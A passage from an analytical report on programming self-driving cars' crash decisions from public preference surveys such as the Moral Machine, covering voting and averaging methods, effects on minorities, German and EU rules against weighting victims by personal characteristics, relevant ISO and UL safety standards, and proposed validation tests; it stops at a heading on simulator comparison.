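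Giving each action a fixed score does prevent one kind of erratic behaviour, because removing a losing option can't change the winner. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, lacks this protection. Suppose that half the voters rank five possible paths in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If the car's planner had never generated u and v, y would have won by 3 to 2, so who gets hit would depend on whether the planner generated two paths that no voter ranks first.

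### What the 98% measures

The paper reports that the summary model is 98.2% accurate when there are two options and 95.1% accurate when there are ten. In each of 3,000 test cases, the researchers picked visitors at random, drew a ranking from each one's fitted model, combined the rankings with a Borda count, and checked whether the summary model chose the same winner. The score therefore measures how little the result changes when one averaged model replaces 1.3 million separate ones, not how well the summary model predicts people's decisions. If the separate models were all wrong about their visitors in the same way, the score could still be 98%.

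Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the learning step only on simulated voters, because nobody knows which outcomes the real 1.3 million visitors would collectively choose. They could still have held out some of each visitor's answers and tested the model's predictions of them, as Kim and colleagues later did.

In the simulations, 20 artificial voters each made 30 comparisons between options with 10 features. Models trained on these comparisons picked the right collective winner 84.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% with 40 voters and fell to 74.6% with 20 voters and 20 features. Real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, with 23 features, so their individual models should be less accurate. Random errors would largely cancel out among so many people, though. As in Wiedeman and colleagues' simulation, the artificial voters chose by adding up weighted features,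 which real people may not do.

### Three people, two answers

Even when every individual model is correct, the decision can depend on how the designer combines people's views. Suppose three people compare actions A and B. The table gives each person's score difference and the probability of choosing A under the logit formula.

| Person | Score for A minus score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
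| First | +0.5 | 62% |
| Second | +0.5 | 62% |
| Third | -3.0 | 5% |
| Average | -0.67 | 43% |

Two of the three people prefer A, so a majority vote chooses A. The average score is negative, so averaging chooses B.

Averaging people's probabilities also gives B here, but it can give a different result from averaging their scores. If the first two people each preferred A by 1.0, the average chance of choosing A would be just over 50%, while the average score would still favour B. Noothigattu and colleagues' test compares these two methods, because with two options their Borda count picks whichever action comes first in more of the sampled rankings, which in effect averages people's probabilities. The 98.2% agreement shows that the two methods rarely differ on the Moral Machine models, but the test doesn't measure how often either one differs from a count of which action each person prefers.

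A choice survey shows which option a person picks and how consistently she picks it, but not how much she cares. It therefore can't show that the third person cares much more than the others, which could make it fair for averaging to give her more influence. She may just answer more predictably. If she and the first person care equally about the outcome, averaging gives her six times as much influence because her answers are more consistent.

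The problem is worse when each person answers so few questions that many sets of weights fit her answers perfectly. Doubling all the weights in such a set raises the probability the model assigns to her answers, so the likelihood has no maximum. The size of her weights then depends on where the software stops, which affects how much her preferences count in the average. The paper describes no safeguard against this, but it does recommend Kim and colleagues' hierarchical approach for people with few answers, which would help.

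### What averaging does to a minority

The third person got her way because her weights were large. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagine a population in which everyone's weights have the same overall size. It has two groups, each with identical members, and they ask how often the smaller group wins when the two disagree.

If there are only two attributes, one can draw each group's weights as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. When the options are spread evenly in every direction, the minority's share of the disputed cases is:

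`angle between the average and the majority / angle between the minority and the majority`

Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the two groups' arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree half the time. The average arrow then lies about 23 degrees from the majority's (the angle whose tangent is 0.3/0.7), and the minority wins 26% of the disagreements (23/90). The same formula gives the other rows.

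| How often the groups disagree | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| One choice in three | 28% |
| One in two | 26% |
| Two in three | 21% |
| Five in six | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and it loses most heavily when it disagrees most with the majority. Real crash dilemmas aren't spread evenly in every direction, so these percentages won't apply to them. The minority also does better under averaging than under a simple majority vote, where it would win nothing.

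People may also exaggerate their answers if they know the results will govern cars. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report weights that make the average match its true preferences exactly, whatever the minority reports. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority gets its way wherever the groups disagree. With a 30% minority, such an outcome exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of choices. Group members don't need to coordinate, but they need to know how large each group is and which way the average leans. Few survey respondents would know this, although campaigners could tell them.

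Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and the minority gets its exact share of decisions on average. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. For cars, the frequency of the draw would also matter. A single draw for the whole fleet would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding every crash, while a new draw for each crash would let it decide about 30% of them.

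*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules on preferences learned from the Moral Machine over series of 100 decisions. A single combined model performed much like approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, which suggests that it favours the majority. A voting rule can be fairer over a series of decisions if it gives more influence to people who lost earlier ones. That might suit a committee that allocates grants, but in traffic, whom a car hits would depend on whose preferences prevailed in earlier crashes.

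### Prejudice, cost and policy

Treating voters fairly doesn't protect the people they are prejudiced against. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare executives over homeless people, and a perfectly accurate model would reproduce that preference. Jaques partly blames the site, which encouraged people to express their biases by forcing them to choose, often with nothing to go on except labels such as "homeless" or "doctor". The labels are also poor measures of social value. She points out that many homeless people are combat veterans, and that Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, was a doctor. Her objection is weaker against surveys that let people ask for equal treatment, since Paulo and colleagues' participants mostly chose it when they could.

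Respondents' answers also have no consequences for them. Someone with a home can choose to sacrifice a homeless person knowing that the rule would never be used against her. Asking people to imagine themselves in each role might help, but it can't make them bear the consequences.

The objection Jaques considers deepest is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Survey respondents judge what a car should do in one crash, but a decision rule applies to every crash, and people change their behaviour in response to it. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid pedestrians in the road, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the road. If cars spared people who cross legally at the expense of those who don't, jaywalking would in effect carry the death penalty. If cars always spared children over elderly people, supermarket car parks would become so dangerous for elderly people that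 they would lose access to public space.

The car-park example is exaggerated, because a car moving that slowly can almost always stop. But small effects do add up when they fall on the same group of people. Suppose a fleet faces 100 crashes a year in which it must hit either a young person or an old one. It would hit about 50 old people if it chose at random, and 100 if it followed the majority's preference for sparing the young. A respondent who would spare the young person in each crash might still object to the total.

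Researchers could ask her about the total directly, so this objection applies more to the usual survey question than to surveys in general. Jaques herself wonders whether someone could build an equally engaging game about policies. She also thinks considering the policy would draw attention to better options, such as guardrails and well-placed crossings.

A better survey question wouldn't remove the gap between what people prefer and what is right. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022), a summary of a paper by Etienne, describes the moral compasses that the Moral Machine recorded as "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone". Combining people's answers wouldn't remove errors that respondents have in common.

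A supporter can try to justify acting on the model's predictions in two ways. She can treat public judgments as evidence of what is right, but then she must be willing to discard them when there is a good argument against them. Or she can argue that people are entitled to a say in rules that put them at risk. In that case, who took part and on what terms matters more than how well the model predicts their answers.

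### Public opinion filtered by principle

Those who treat public opinion as evidence can make it one input among several. Policymakers would find out what the public thinks, reject preferences that no acceptable principle supports, and use the rest. This resembles reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that compares judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises either until they fit. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments rather than one philosopher.

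The preference for saving more lives would probably pass such a filter, since many moral theories support it, at least when all else is equal. The preference for saving executives would fail. The preference for saving the young is harder to judge. It has some support from the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, but it conflicts with the view that every life counts equally, and Germany's ethics commission has rejected it for cars.

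Even if moral principles can overrule survey results, policymakers can use the results to choose between morally acceptable rules and to anticipate which decisions they will have to explain. Awad and colleagues used their results in the second way when they warned of a backlash over children. Using them to choose between rules is more difficult, because the choices that principles leave open include close ones, such as whether to swerve to save two people rather than one, and survey answers depend most on the wording in those cases.

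Noothigattu and colleagues suggest something similar. They admit that features such as gender and profession are contentious, and hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, falling back on the public's choice when the principles don't settle a case. A car could then always reach a decision. But leaving a forbidden attribute out of the model may not remove its influence. If the homeless people in a survey's scenarios were shown crossing illegally more often than other people, and the designer refitted the model without homelessness, part of the respondents' prejudice against homeless people would reappear as a heavier penalty for crossing illegally.

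### Deliberation instead of a one-off survey

Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula for combining preferences can reconcile people whose values conflict. They cite work by Landemore and Page and by Pierson suggesting that voting with discussion can lead to better results than voting alone. They want systems like this to include channels for debate.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system built with better-informed participants for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had to live with the results. They answered questions rather than deliberating, and many answered as many as 100. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A rule for cars would affect almost everyone, so a deliberative panel could include only a tiny sample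 of those affected. Before deciding, however, the panel could hear from engineers and disabled pedestrians and see what a proposed rule would do over a year.

Discussion can also spread conformity. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, simply telling people what most others had chosen changed their answers. A panel that deliberates for several weekends may also reach conclusions that outsiders find strange. Deliberation may therefore produce a rule that is better considered than the survey average but less acceptable to the public.

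### What would count as validation

How a preference model should be validated depends on why public preferences are thought to matter. Supporters of the voting system should want researchers to have a fresh sample of people vote on new dilemmas, then check whether the summary model picks the same winners. To address Feffer and colleagues' concern, researchers would use the same data to measure what share of the disputed cases each group wins. Someone who relies on public acceptance needs the model to predict purchases, or reactions to reports of actual crashes, and could ignore how well it predicts moral judgments.

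No test of prediction would satisfy Jaques, because she would want to know who gains and who loses across the whole fleet, and how people would change where they walk. Those who favour filtering would need a defensible reason for every attribute the car uses. They should also state their principles before seeing the survey results, so that they can't just reject answers they dislike.

Supporters of deliberation would look for agreement after discussion, especially among the people the rule puts at greater risk. They could test whether that agreement depends on who is on the panel by giving a second panel the same evidence. If the two panels chose opposite rules, neither choice would be a good basis for programming a car, even if a model predicted both panels' votes accurately.

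## What does the law allow a vehicle to take into account?

German and European Union rules forbid a car that can't avoid endangering someone from weighing the people at risk by their personal characteristics, which excludes some public preferences about crash dilemmas. Neither set of rules settles whether the car may consider how many people are at risk, so the law leaves open whether it may follow the best-supported preference in the surveys, which is to save more lives.

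### The German ethics commission

The ban began as advice from an ethics commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

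Rule 9 also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The ethics commission reconciled these statements by distinguishing a decision made during an emergency from one made long before it. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. A programmer, however, doesn't know in advance who will be harmed. The ethics commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. It concluded that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally.

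A rule of saving the larger group can fail that condition. Suppose a fleet faces 100 crashes in which it must kill either two people or one. If it chose at random, about 150 people would die, and each person involved would have a 50% chance of dying. If it always saved the pair, 100 would die. If everyone is equally likely to be the one alone, each person's risk falls to one in three. But if the lone person is always a cyclist and the pair are always pedestrians, the pedestrians' risk falls to zero and the cyclists' doubles to 100%. A designer relying on this argument would need traffic data on who tends to be in the smaller group.

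The ethics commission was more cautious about the emergency itself and refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Its members couldn't agree on this, and they recommended further study.

The Swedish rockfall survey shows why this distinction matters. The falling rock threatens only the passengers, and the pedestrians are safe unless the car swerves. Under the simple logit model, the car swerves when there are five passengers and one pedestrian, which looks like the sacrifice that the ethics commission rejected. Rule 9 also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't. That would count against swerving if pedestrians on a crossing are uninvolved, but the rule doesn't define who is uninvolved.

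Rule 8 is a more general objection to writing any decision rule for these cases. A German driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards that she wasn't culpable. The ethics commission argued that such judgments depend on the circumstances and are hard to turn into general instructions in advance. Robinson and colleagues' reply that braking in a straight line is itself a policy applies here too, but it doesn't show that a vehicle's policy should come from a survey.

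### From advice to binding law

Germany made part of rule 9 binding in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved operating areas. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, summarises the requirements. Under section 1e(2), number 2, the car must obey traffic law and have a system for avoiding accidents. If it can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, such as property or health, it must weigh them, giving human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it may not weight lives by personal characteristics.

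The summary of section 1e has no equivalent of the ban on offsetting victims, the remark about reducing the number of injuries, or the protection for uninvolved people. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. That term fits the Act's treatment of the number of victims but is too strong for age or sex, where the Act does limit what a designer may do.

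On 26 March 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag passed a further amendment to the Act, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The research service's summary, completed two months later, still lists the ban on weighting by personal characteristics.

The EU adopted nearly the same ban in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Three points in Annex II bear directly on crash dilemmas:

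- Point 2.1.1.1 bars any weighting by personal characteristics when there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life".
- Point 2.1.1.2 bars the system from subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of those inside.
- Point 2.1.2 states that the system's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The second point rules out a car that always protects its passengers, which is the kind Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents were most willing to buy. The protection is one-sided, because point 2.1.1.2 doesn't forbid putting people outside the car ahead of its passengers. The German ethics commission had taken the more balanced view that nobody should have to accept a duty to die for others merely because they are using a car.

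*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the three points unchanged. It prepared for the approval of automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, whereas the approval scheme had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The dilemma rules will hardly ever matter for valet parking, the first use exempt from that limit, because it takes place at very low speed.

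### How well the car has to drive

The ban on weighting is separate from the safety standard for the whole system. Article 2(28) of the EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable services and situations. Under point 7.1.1, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The German ethics commission had also asked for less harm overall than human driving causes.

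A car could meet a standard like this while breaking the ban. If only one serious crash in a thousand were a genuine dilemma, a rule that always spared the young would barely change overall casualty figures, so an authority would have to examine the decision rule itself.

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority has some power to check autonomous vehicles for breaches. Under an ordinance reproduced on Verkehrslexikon, a German traffic-law reference site, manufacturers submit a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios, and the authority can demand further information. Finding a breach after a crash would be harder. Point 9 of the EU annex requires the car to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with the time, place and software version, but not which alternatives the car considered or how it scored them. An investigator would have to reconstruct the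 scene and run the same version of the software on it.

Other legal systems focus on the general standard of driving. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. These must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety through their use. The Act itself has no rule for choosing between victims, but the statement would be an obvious place to add one.

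United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires that an active system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It gives designers little guidance on collisions that nobody could have prevented. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was in preparation in early 2026, and its wording matters for Europe because the EU makes some UN vehicle regulations compulsory.

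In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale, while the states control licensing and most traffic law. In voluntary guidance in 2016, the federal government asked developers to address ethical considerations, but it dropped the topic from the guidance that replaced it in 2017. A manufacturer whose vehicles took pedestrians' ages into account might have to defend that choice in court after a crash, without having had to justify it to a federal regulator before sale.

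### Which survey attributes are lawful?

The table below roughly sorts the usual survey attributes by how German and EU law treat them. Parts of the table are interpretation, because the EU regulation doesn't define "personal characteristics".

| Attribute | Status when lives are at risk either way |
|---|---|
| Age, including "years of life already lived" | Barred |
| Sex | Barred |
| Social status or occupation | Barred |
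| Physical fitness | Barred |
| Number of people | Unsettled |
| Whether the victim was breaking the law | Unsettled |
| Lawfulness of the car's own manoeuvre | Required in normal driving, less clear in an emergency |
| Being inside or outside the car | People outside can't count for less (EU) |
| Type of road user, such as cyclist or lorry driver | Allowed |
| Animals and property | Must rank below human life |

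The ethics commission's examples don't include social status, but a ban on weighting by personal characteristics would make little sense if it allowed a car to prefer executives to homeless people.

The ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't obviously cover the number of people at risk, because that number describes a group rather than any person in it. Point 2.1.1 of the EU annex also requires the system to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, which most naturally involves adding those risks up. However, under a German constitutional principle, the state may not trade lives against each other. A designer therefore has a reasonable argument for counting lives in Germany, but the law doesn't clearly permit it.

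The ban may not cover breaking a traffic rule, because that is something a person does. But people often consider who someone is when judging how much to blame her. Most would blame a six-year-old less than an adult for running into the road. A car that made the same allowance would be using age, while one that didn't would treat the child as fully responsible. Leaving blame out of the decision avoids this problem but discards a preference that was strong in the Swedish survey.

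Point 1.3 requires the car itself to comply with traffic rules, so compliance can't be traded off against other considerations. The Dutch ethical goal function instead gives compliance a weight, so other attributes can outweigh even a severe violation. The annex expressly allows for evasive steering in an emergency, but whether the car may cross a solid line while doing so depends on the traffic law of the country it is in.

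The law requires that human life take priority, but a plain weighted sum can't guarantee this, because smaller penalties can add up to outweigh a life, as they did in Agrawal and colleagues' example of the pregnant woman and the cat. A designer would need a separate stage that compares the danger to human life before considering anything else. The first stage of the Dutch function isn't enough, because it groups death with severe injury and uses the weights to choose between them.

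The ethics commission acknowledged that ranking people above property can backfire, for instance if avoiding a pedestrian makes a tanker spill its oil or cuts off a city's power. It adopted the ranking anyway because the ranking would work in most cases and cars couldn't yet assess such consequences.

Vulnerability is harder to separate from personal characteristics. A car may take into account that a cyclist has less protection than someone in a lorry. An eighty-year-old is also more likely to die than a thirty-year-old hit at the same speed, but a car that used this fact to choose between them would be weighting by age or physical constitution. The EU annex lists wheelchair users among the road users that a car must detect and respond to, so the car can leave them more room, but it is less clear whether it may favour them when it must hit someone.

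What a vehicle may take into account depends largely on when the ban applies. Both texts cover risks to life as well as certain deaths. On a narrow reading, the ban applies only when a serious collision is imminent, so a car may slow down outside a school because children tend to run out. On a broad reading, it could cover ordinary driving, since a car overtaking a cyclist also divides risk between the cyclist and people in oncoming traffic. The broad reading would bar a planner from giving a child's injuries extra weight in everyday manoeuvres. The planner could still predict that a child might move suddenly, because that prediction concerns how likely a collision is rather than how much it matters.

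Once a designer removes the attributes the law bars and sets the priorities it requires, the survey mainly contributes weights for the number of people at risk and for blame, the two attributes whose legal status is unsettled. Sensors and crash data supply the other lawful inputs, such as the probability of hitting a cyclist and the likely severity of her injuries.

### Removing an attribute creates a new model

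A designer who has to remove age from a fitted model can delete the age weight and keep the other weights, or refit the model without age to the same survey answers. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose respondents' answers follow a model with invented weights of +0.4 for each extra life saved, -0.6 for leaving the lane and +1.0 for sparing children instead of adults. In every question, the car can stay in its lane and kill two people or swerve and kill one. In 80% of the questions, the two people are children and the one is an adult. In the other 20%, the two are adults and the one is a child.

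If the designer deletes the age weight, the score for swerving is below the score for staying, so the car stays in its lane:

`0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2`

If she refits the model without age, it can no longer distinguish the two kinds of question, so it reproduces the overall share of answers in favour of swerving. When the pair are children, swerving leads by 0.8 and 69% choose it. When the lone person is the child, swerving trails by 1.2 and 23% choose it:

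`(0.8 × 0.69) + (0.2 × 0.23) ≈ 0.60`

The refitted model predicts that a majority would favor swerving, so the car swerves. It does so even when everyone involved is an adult, although only 45% of respondents would want it to in that case. The model no longer has an age attribute, but the respondents' preference for children has become part of the weight it gives to the larger group.

A balanced survey prevents this leak, but the other weights still change. Suppose that one extra life is worth 1.0 and sparing children is worth 2.0, and that the children are equally often on either side. With one extra life at stake, 95% of respondents save the larger group when it contains the children and 27% when it doesn't, an average of 61%. The refitted weight for an extra life is then:

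`ln(0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 0.45`

The weight falls by more than half because the model now treats the influence of age as random variation. If every remaining weight shrank in the same proportion, the highest-scoring action would stay the same, but the predicted probabilities would move towards 50%. A car programmed to follow the survey only when it showed a clear majority would therefore behave differently.

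Deleting the weight seems closer to the law's purpose, because the resulting model estimates what respondents would want if everyone were the same age. But this works only if age doesn't change how much the other attributes matter. If respondents care about the number of lives mainly when children are involved, no single weight for a life will be right. A better solution is to run a new survey in which the two sides never differ in a barred attribute, and fit the model to those answers. This would also help with a shortage of information like the one in the Dutch survey, where removing age would leave the critical model with 11 differences instead of 14 to estimate from twelve questions.

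Whichever method she uses, the designer can't assume the original model's accuracy still holds. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, giving each type of character its own weight, instead of distinguishing only people from animals, raised held-out accuracy by about ten points. Most of that gain presumably comes from characteristics such as age, sex and status, which a lawful car would have to ignore.

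Accuracy without those separate weights isn't a fair measure of a lawful model either, because respondents could see characteristics that the model is supposed to ignore. A fair test uses new questions in which the two sides match on every barred characteristic. The designer should recalculate the ceiling and a simple rule's score on the same questions, since both will have changed.

The designer also has to check that the car doesn't infer a barred attribute from other information. If a learned planner uses camera images, reading a list of its weights won't show whether it ignores age. She can instead test it on pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is a child or an adult, keeping the collision probabilities the same. If the car changes whom it endangers, it is probably using age or something closely tied to it, such as height. The probabilities need to match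 because a child may be harder to see or move less predictably, and the car may lawfully respond to those differences.

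## What tests would a decision module have to pass before deployment?

Pairs of simulated scenes can show whether a car uses an attribute the law bars it from using, but a module that obeys the law can still choose badly. Engineers have detailed standards for testing vehicle software, but most concern whether a system is safe to use and give little help in deciding which of two people a car should hit.

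### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes five of the six main standards relevant to a decision module. Its *Road vehicles* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It would apply if a memory error changed the weight for a death from -0.8 to +0.8, so that options that killed more people scored higher. ISO reviewed the part on software in 2024 and kept it in force. In March 2026 it was still drafting a new edition of the opening part.

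A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a component performs too poorly or because the developer specified the wrong behaviour. A camera that works normally but can't see one pedestrian behind another is an example of poor performance. The published Dutch weights, under which a car would kill someone rather than cross briefly into a bus lane and injure them, would probably count as a bad specification. But when every option kills somebody, a standard that aims to remove "unreasonable risk" doesn't specify which option is better.

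ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers errors in vehicle components that use AI, mainly machine learning. These components include the perception networks that would count and locate pedestrians for the module. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole automated driving system, from design to monitoring on the road. It applies to level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and to level 4 systems, which need no human but work only in certain places or conditions. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published in April 2025.

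UL 4600, a standard from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, is built around the safety case. The organization's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The organization describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so meeting them doesn't guarantee a good argument.

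Judging by their published scopes, none of these five standards tells a designer how to choose between victims. The exception among the six is ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), or ISO 39003. Its scope statement disclaims any guidance on the outcomes of ethical decisions, and manufacturers may certify themselves against it. Even so, clause 7.4.12 of ISO 39003 gives example rules for unavoidable collisions:

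- Protecting human life comes before preventing property damage or minor injuries.
- When lives are at risk on both sides, the car goes by the number of people if the difference is evident.
- If the numbers are equal or nearly so, the car acts to avoid whoever it detected first.
- Age, gender, and physical or mental status play no part.

These rules are much simpler than a preference model, but they have problems too. The standard doesn't define an "evident" difference, so a designer can't tell whether two people against one would qualify. The seemingly neutral rule of avoiding whoever the car detected first will lead it to hit dark-skinned pedestrians more often if its sensors are slower to detect them. The rule about numbers also conflicts with another principle in the same standard, under which the car should do nothing rather than make a manoeuvre that could harm another road user. In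 the Swedish rockfall scenario with five passengers and one pedestrian, the car should swerve under the rule about numbers but stay in lane under the other principle.

ISO 39003 also applies only to level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere. A robotaxi that works only in approved areas is level 4, so the one standard that addresses crash dilemmas doesn't formally cover the driverless cars now on the road. A more general standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes how developers can consider ethical values during design, but gives no specific guidance on algorithms for applying them.

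### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a module does what its specification requires, while validation checks whether the specification was the right one. ISO/TS 5083 covers the two in separate clauses. ISO 39003 also separates them, and its validation includes how other road users perceive the car's conduct.

A module can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Suppose the specification is the published Dutch weights, which give -0.70 for killing someone while obeying traffic law and -1.26 for entering the bus lane and severely injuring them. If a programmer copies the weights correctly, the module kills the person, so it passes verification but should fail validation. Suppose another programmer mistypes the weight for a minor infraction as -0.71 instead of -1.71. Entering the bus lane now scores 0.45 - 0.71 = -0.26, so the module injures the person instead.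 It fails verification, although its decision is almost certainly the one respondents would prefer.

The model's 63.8% accuracy on held-out answers can't verify the module, because Gros and colleagues calculated it from survey answers before anyone wrote software for a car. It also can't validate the specification, because an average over many questions can hide a terrible decision in a few of them, and because matching the answers of Dutch students doesn't show that a car should act on those answers.

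A safety case for the module would have to support at least four claims:

- The module takes over only when the car really has no harmless option.
- It carries out its specification, even when a component fails.
- The specification is lawful, and its decisions are acceptable to the people they put at risk.
- If any of this turns out to be false, the operator will notice and can switch the module off.

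Survey accuracy supports part of the third claim. None of the six standards prescribes the eight stages below. The stages combine the standards' general advice with tests that would fill gaps in existing studies, and they put the cheap tests before the expensive ones.

### Fixing the model and the pass marks

Before collecting new data, the designer would publish the exact model, the tests it will face and the score it needs on each. This practice, called preregistration, prevents her from trying many versions and reporting only the one that passes. If each of 20 independent versions had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 - 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Clause 6.2 of ISO 39003 similarly recommends that assessors state their ethical framework before they start.

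The pass mark for accuracy should depend on how well a simple rule does and the best any aggregate model could do. If those figures were 60% and 75% on the new questions, the designer might require 67.5%, halfway between them. That choice is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it before seeing the result makes it harder to abuse.

She would also publish a list of decisions the car must never make. A computer can check a small model against such a list without any respondents. In the part of the Dutch function that handles serious outcomes, physical harm and psychological damage have two levels each, and the other four attributes have four levels each. That gives 1,024 possible descriptions of an action (2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4) and about 524,000 pairs.

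Checking those pairs shows that the bus lane is one case of a wider problem. In the published weights, even the smallest penalty for breaking traffic law is larger than the difference between the penalties for a death and a severe injury. In 384 pairs, one action is legal and kills someone, the other is illegal and severely injures them, and everything else is the same. A car using these weights would kill the person in all 384.

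A model that fails this check needs different weights or a different formula, and the designer should find that out before paying for another survey. The designer could also forbid the listed decisions and let the model rank the remaining options. This would fit ISO 39003, which defines a driving action policy as a statement that must be true before the car may act. If the people responsible for the car can't agree on the list, they aren't ready to test the module, because they have no standard for judging its decisions.

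### New people and new crashes

The model would then have to predict the answers of people who took no part in fitting it, in types of crash that it has never seen. Both groups of answers need to be large, and the number of answers is a misleading guide to how much information they contain. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 24 answers from one person tell a researcher less about the public than single answers from 24 people. The usual correction is:

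`effective answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per person - 1) × correlation)`

The correlation measures how alike one person's answers are. Gros and colleagues don't report it, but if it were 0.1, their 2,088 answers would carry the information of about 630 independent ones:

`2,088 / (1 + 23 × 0.1) = 2,088 / 3.3 ≈ 630`

The margin of error on the 63.8% would then be about four percentage points instead of two. The formula applies to overall figures, such as accuracy or the share of people who favour swerving. Estimates of attribute weights can lose less precision, because each person sees several levels of each attribute.

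The next table shows how many people a researcher would need for a margin of two points, with the same assumed correlation.

| Answers per person | People needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 460 | 4,600 |
| 24 | 330 | 7,900 |
| 100 | 260 | 26,000 |

Longer questionnaires soon stop helping. Going from 24 answers to 100 saves only about 70 people, and tired respondents may start taking shortcuts.

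The same correction applies to questions. If answers to the same question also had a correlation of 0.1, a survey with 30 questions would give no more information than 30 / 0.1 = 300 independent answers, however many people took part. Testing how the model will do in new crashes therefore takes many more questions, and each respondent could be given a different selection.

A failure with new people would mean that the original sample didn't represent the public, and refitting the model to a broader sample might fix this. A failure with new types of crash is more serious, because it suggests that the formula is wrong. For example, a model without an interaction between age and blame will continue to mispredict people's choices about children who run into the road, however many people answer the survey.

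### Repeating and rewording the questions

The researchers would ask the same people the same questions some weeks later, with the order of the options changed. If people's answers kept changing, that would be a reason to abandon a rule meant to follow each owner's views. For a rule that applies to everyone, individual changes would matter only if they reversed the majority, so the designer would look for crashes in which most respondents favour one action in the first session and the other in the second.

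Establishing a small majority requires a large sample, even if nobody's opinion changes. To distinguish 53% from an even split with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1,070 people to answer the same question. If a majority is too small to establish or doesn't last, designers shouldn't program the car to follow it. They could instead use a default they have justified in some other way, such as braking in lane.

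Researchers would also randomly assign respondents to judge the same crashes as passengers, pedestrians or observers, described in words or shown in animations, and with or without the option of treating everyone equally. They would fit a separate model to each format and compare the models' decisions rather than their weights, because two models with quite different weights can still choose the same action.

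Suppose all the models agree in 85% of a preregistered set of crashes. The designer could follow them in those crashes and use the default in the other 15%. If the models agree in only half, the survey answers depend too much on the question format to serve as a general rule. The designer could still choose one format and defend it on moral grounds, but the public's answers would no longer be her main justification.

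ISO 39003 includes a simple version of this test among its eight checks for proposed rules. Designers imagine that the driver and the person who bears the consequences have switched places, and consider whether the rule would still be acceptable. In a survey with randomly assigned roles, people who have no product to defend answer the same question.

### Comparison with a simulator

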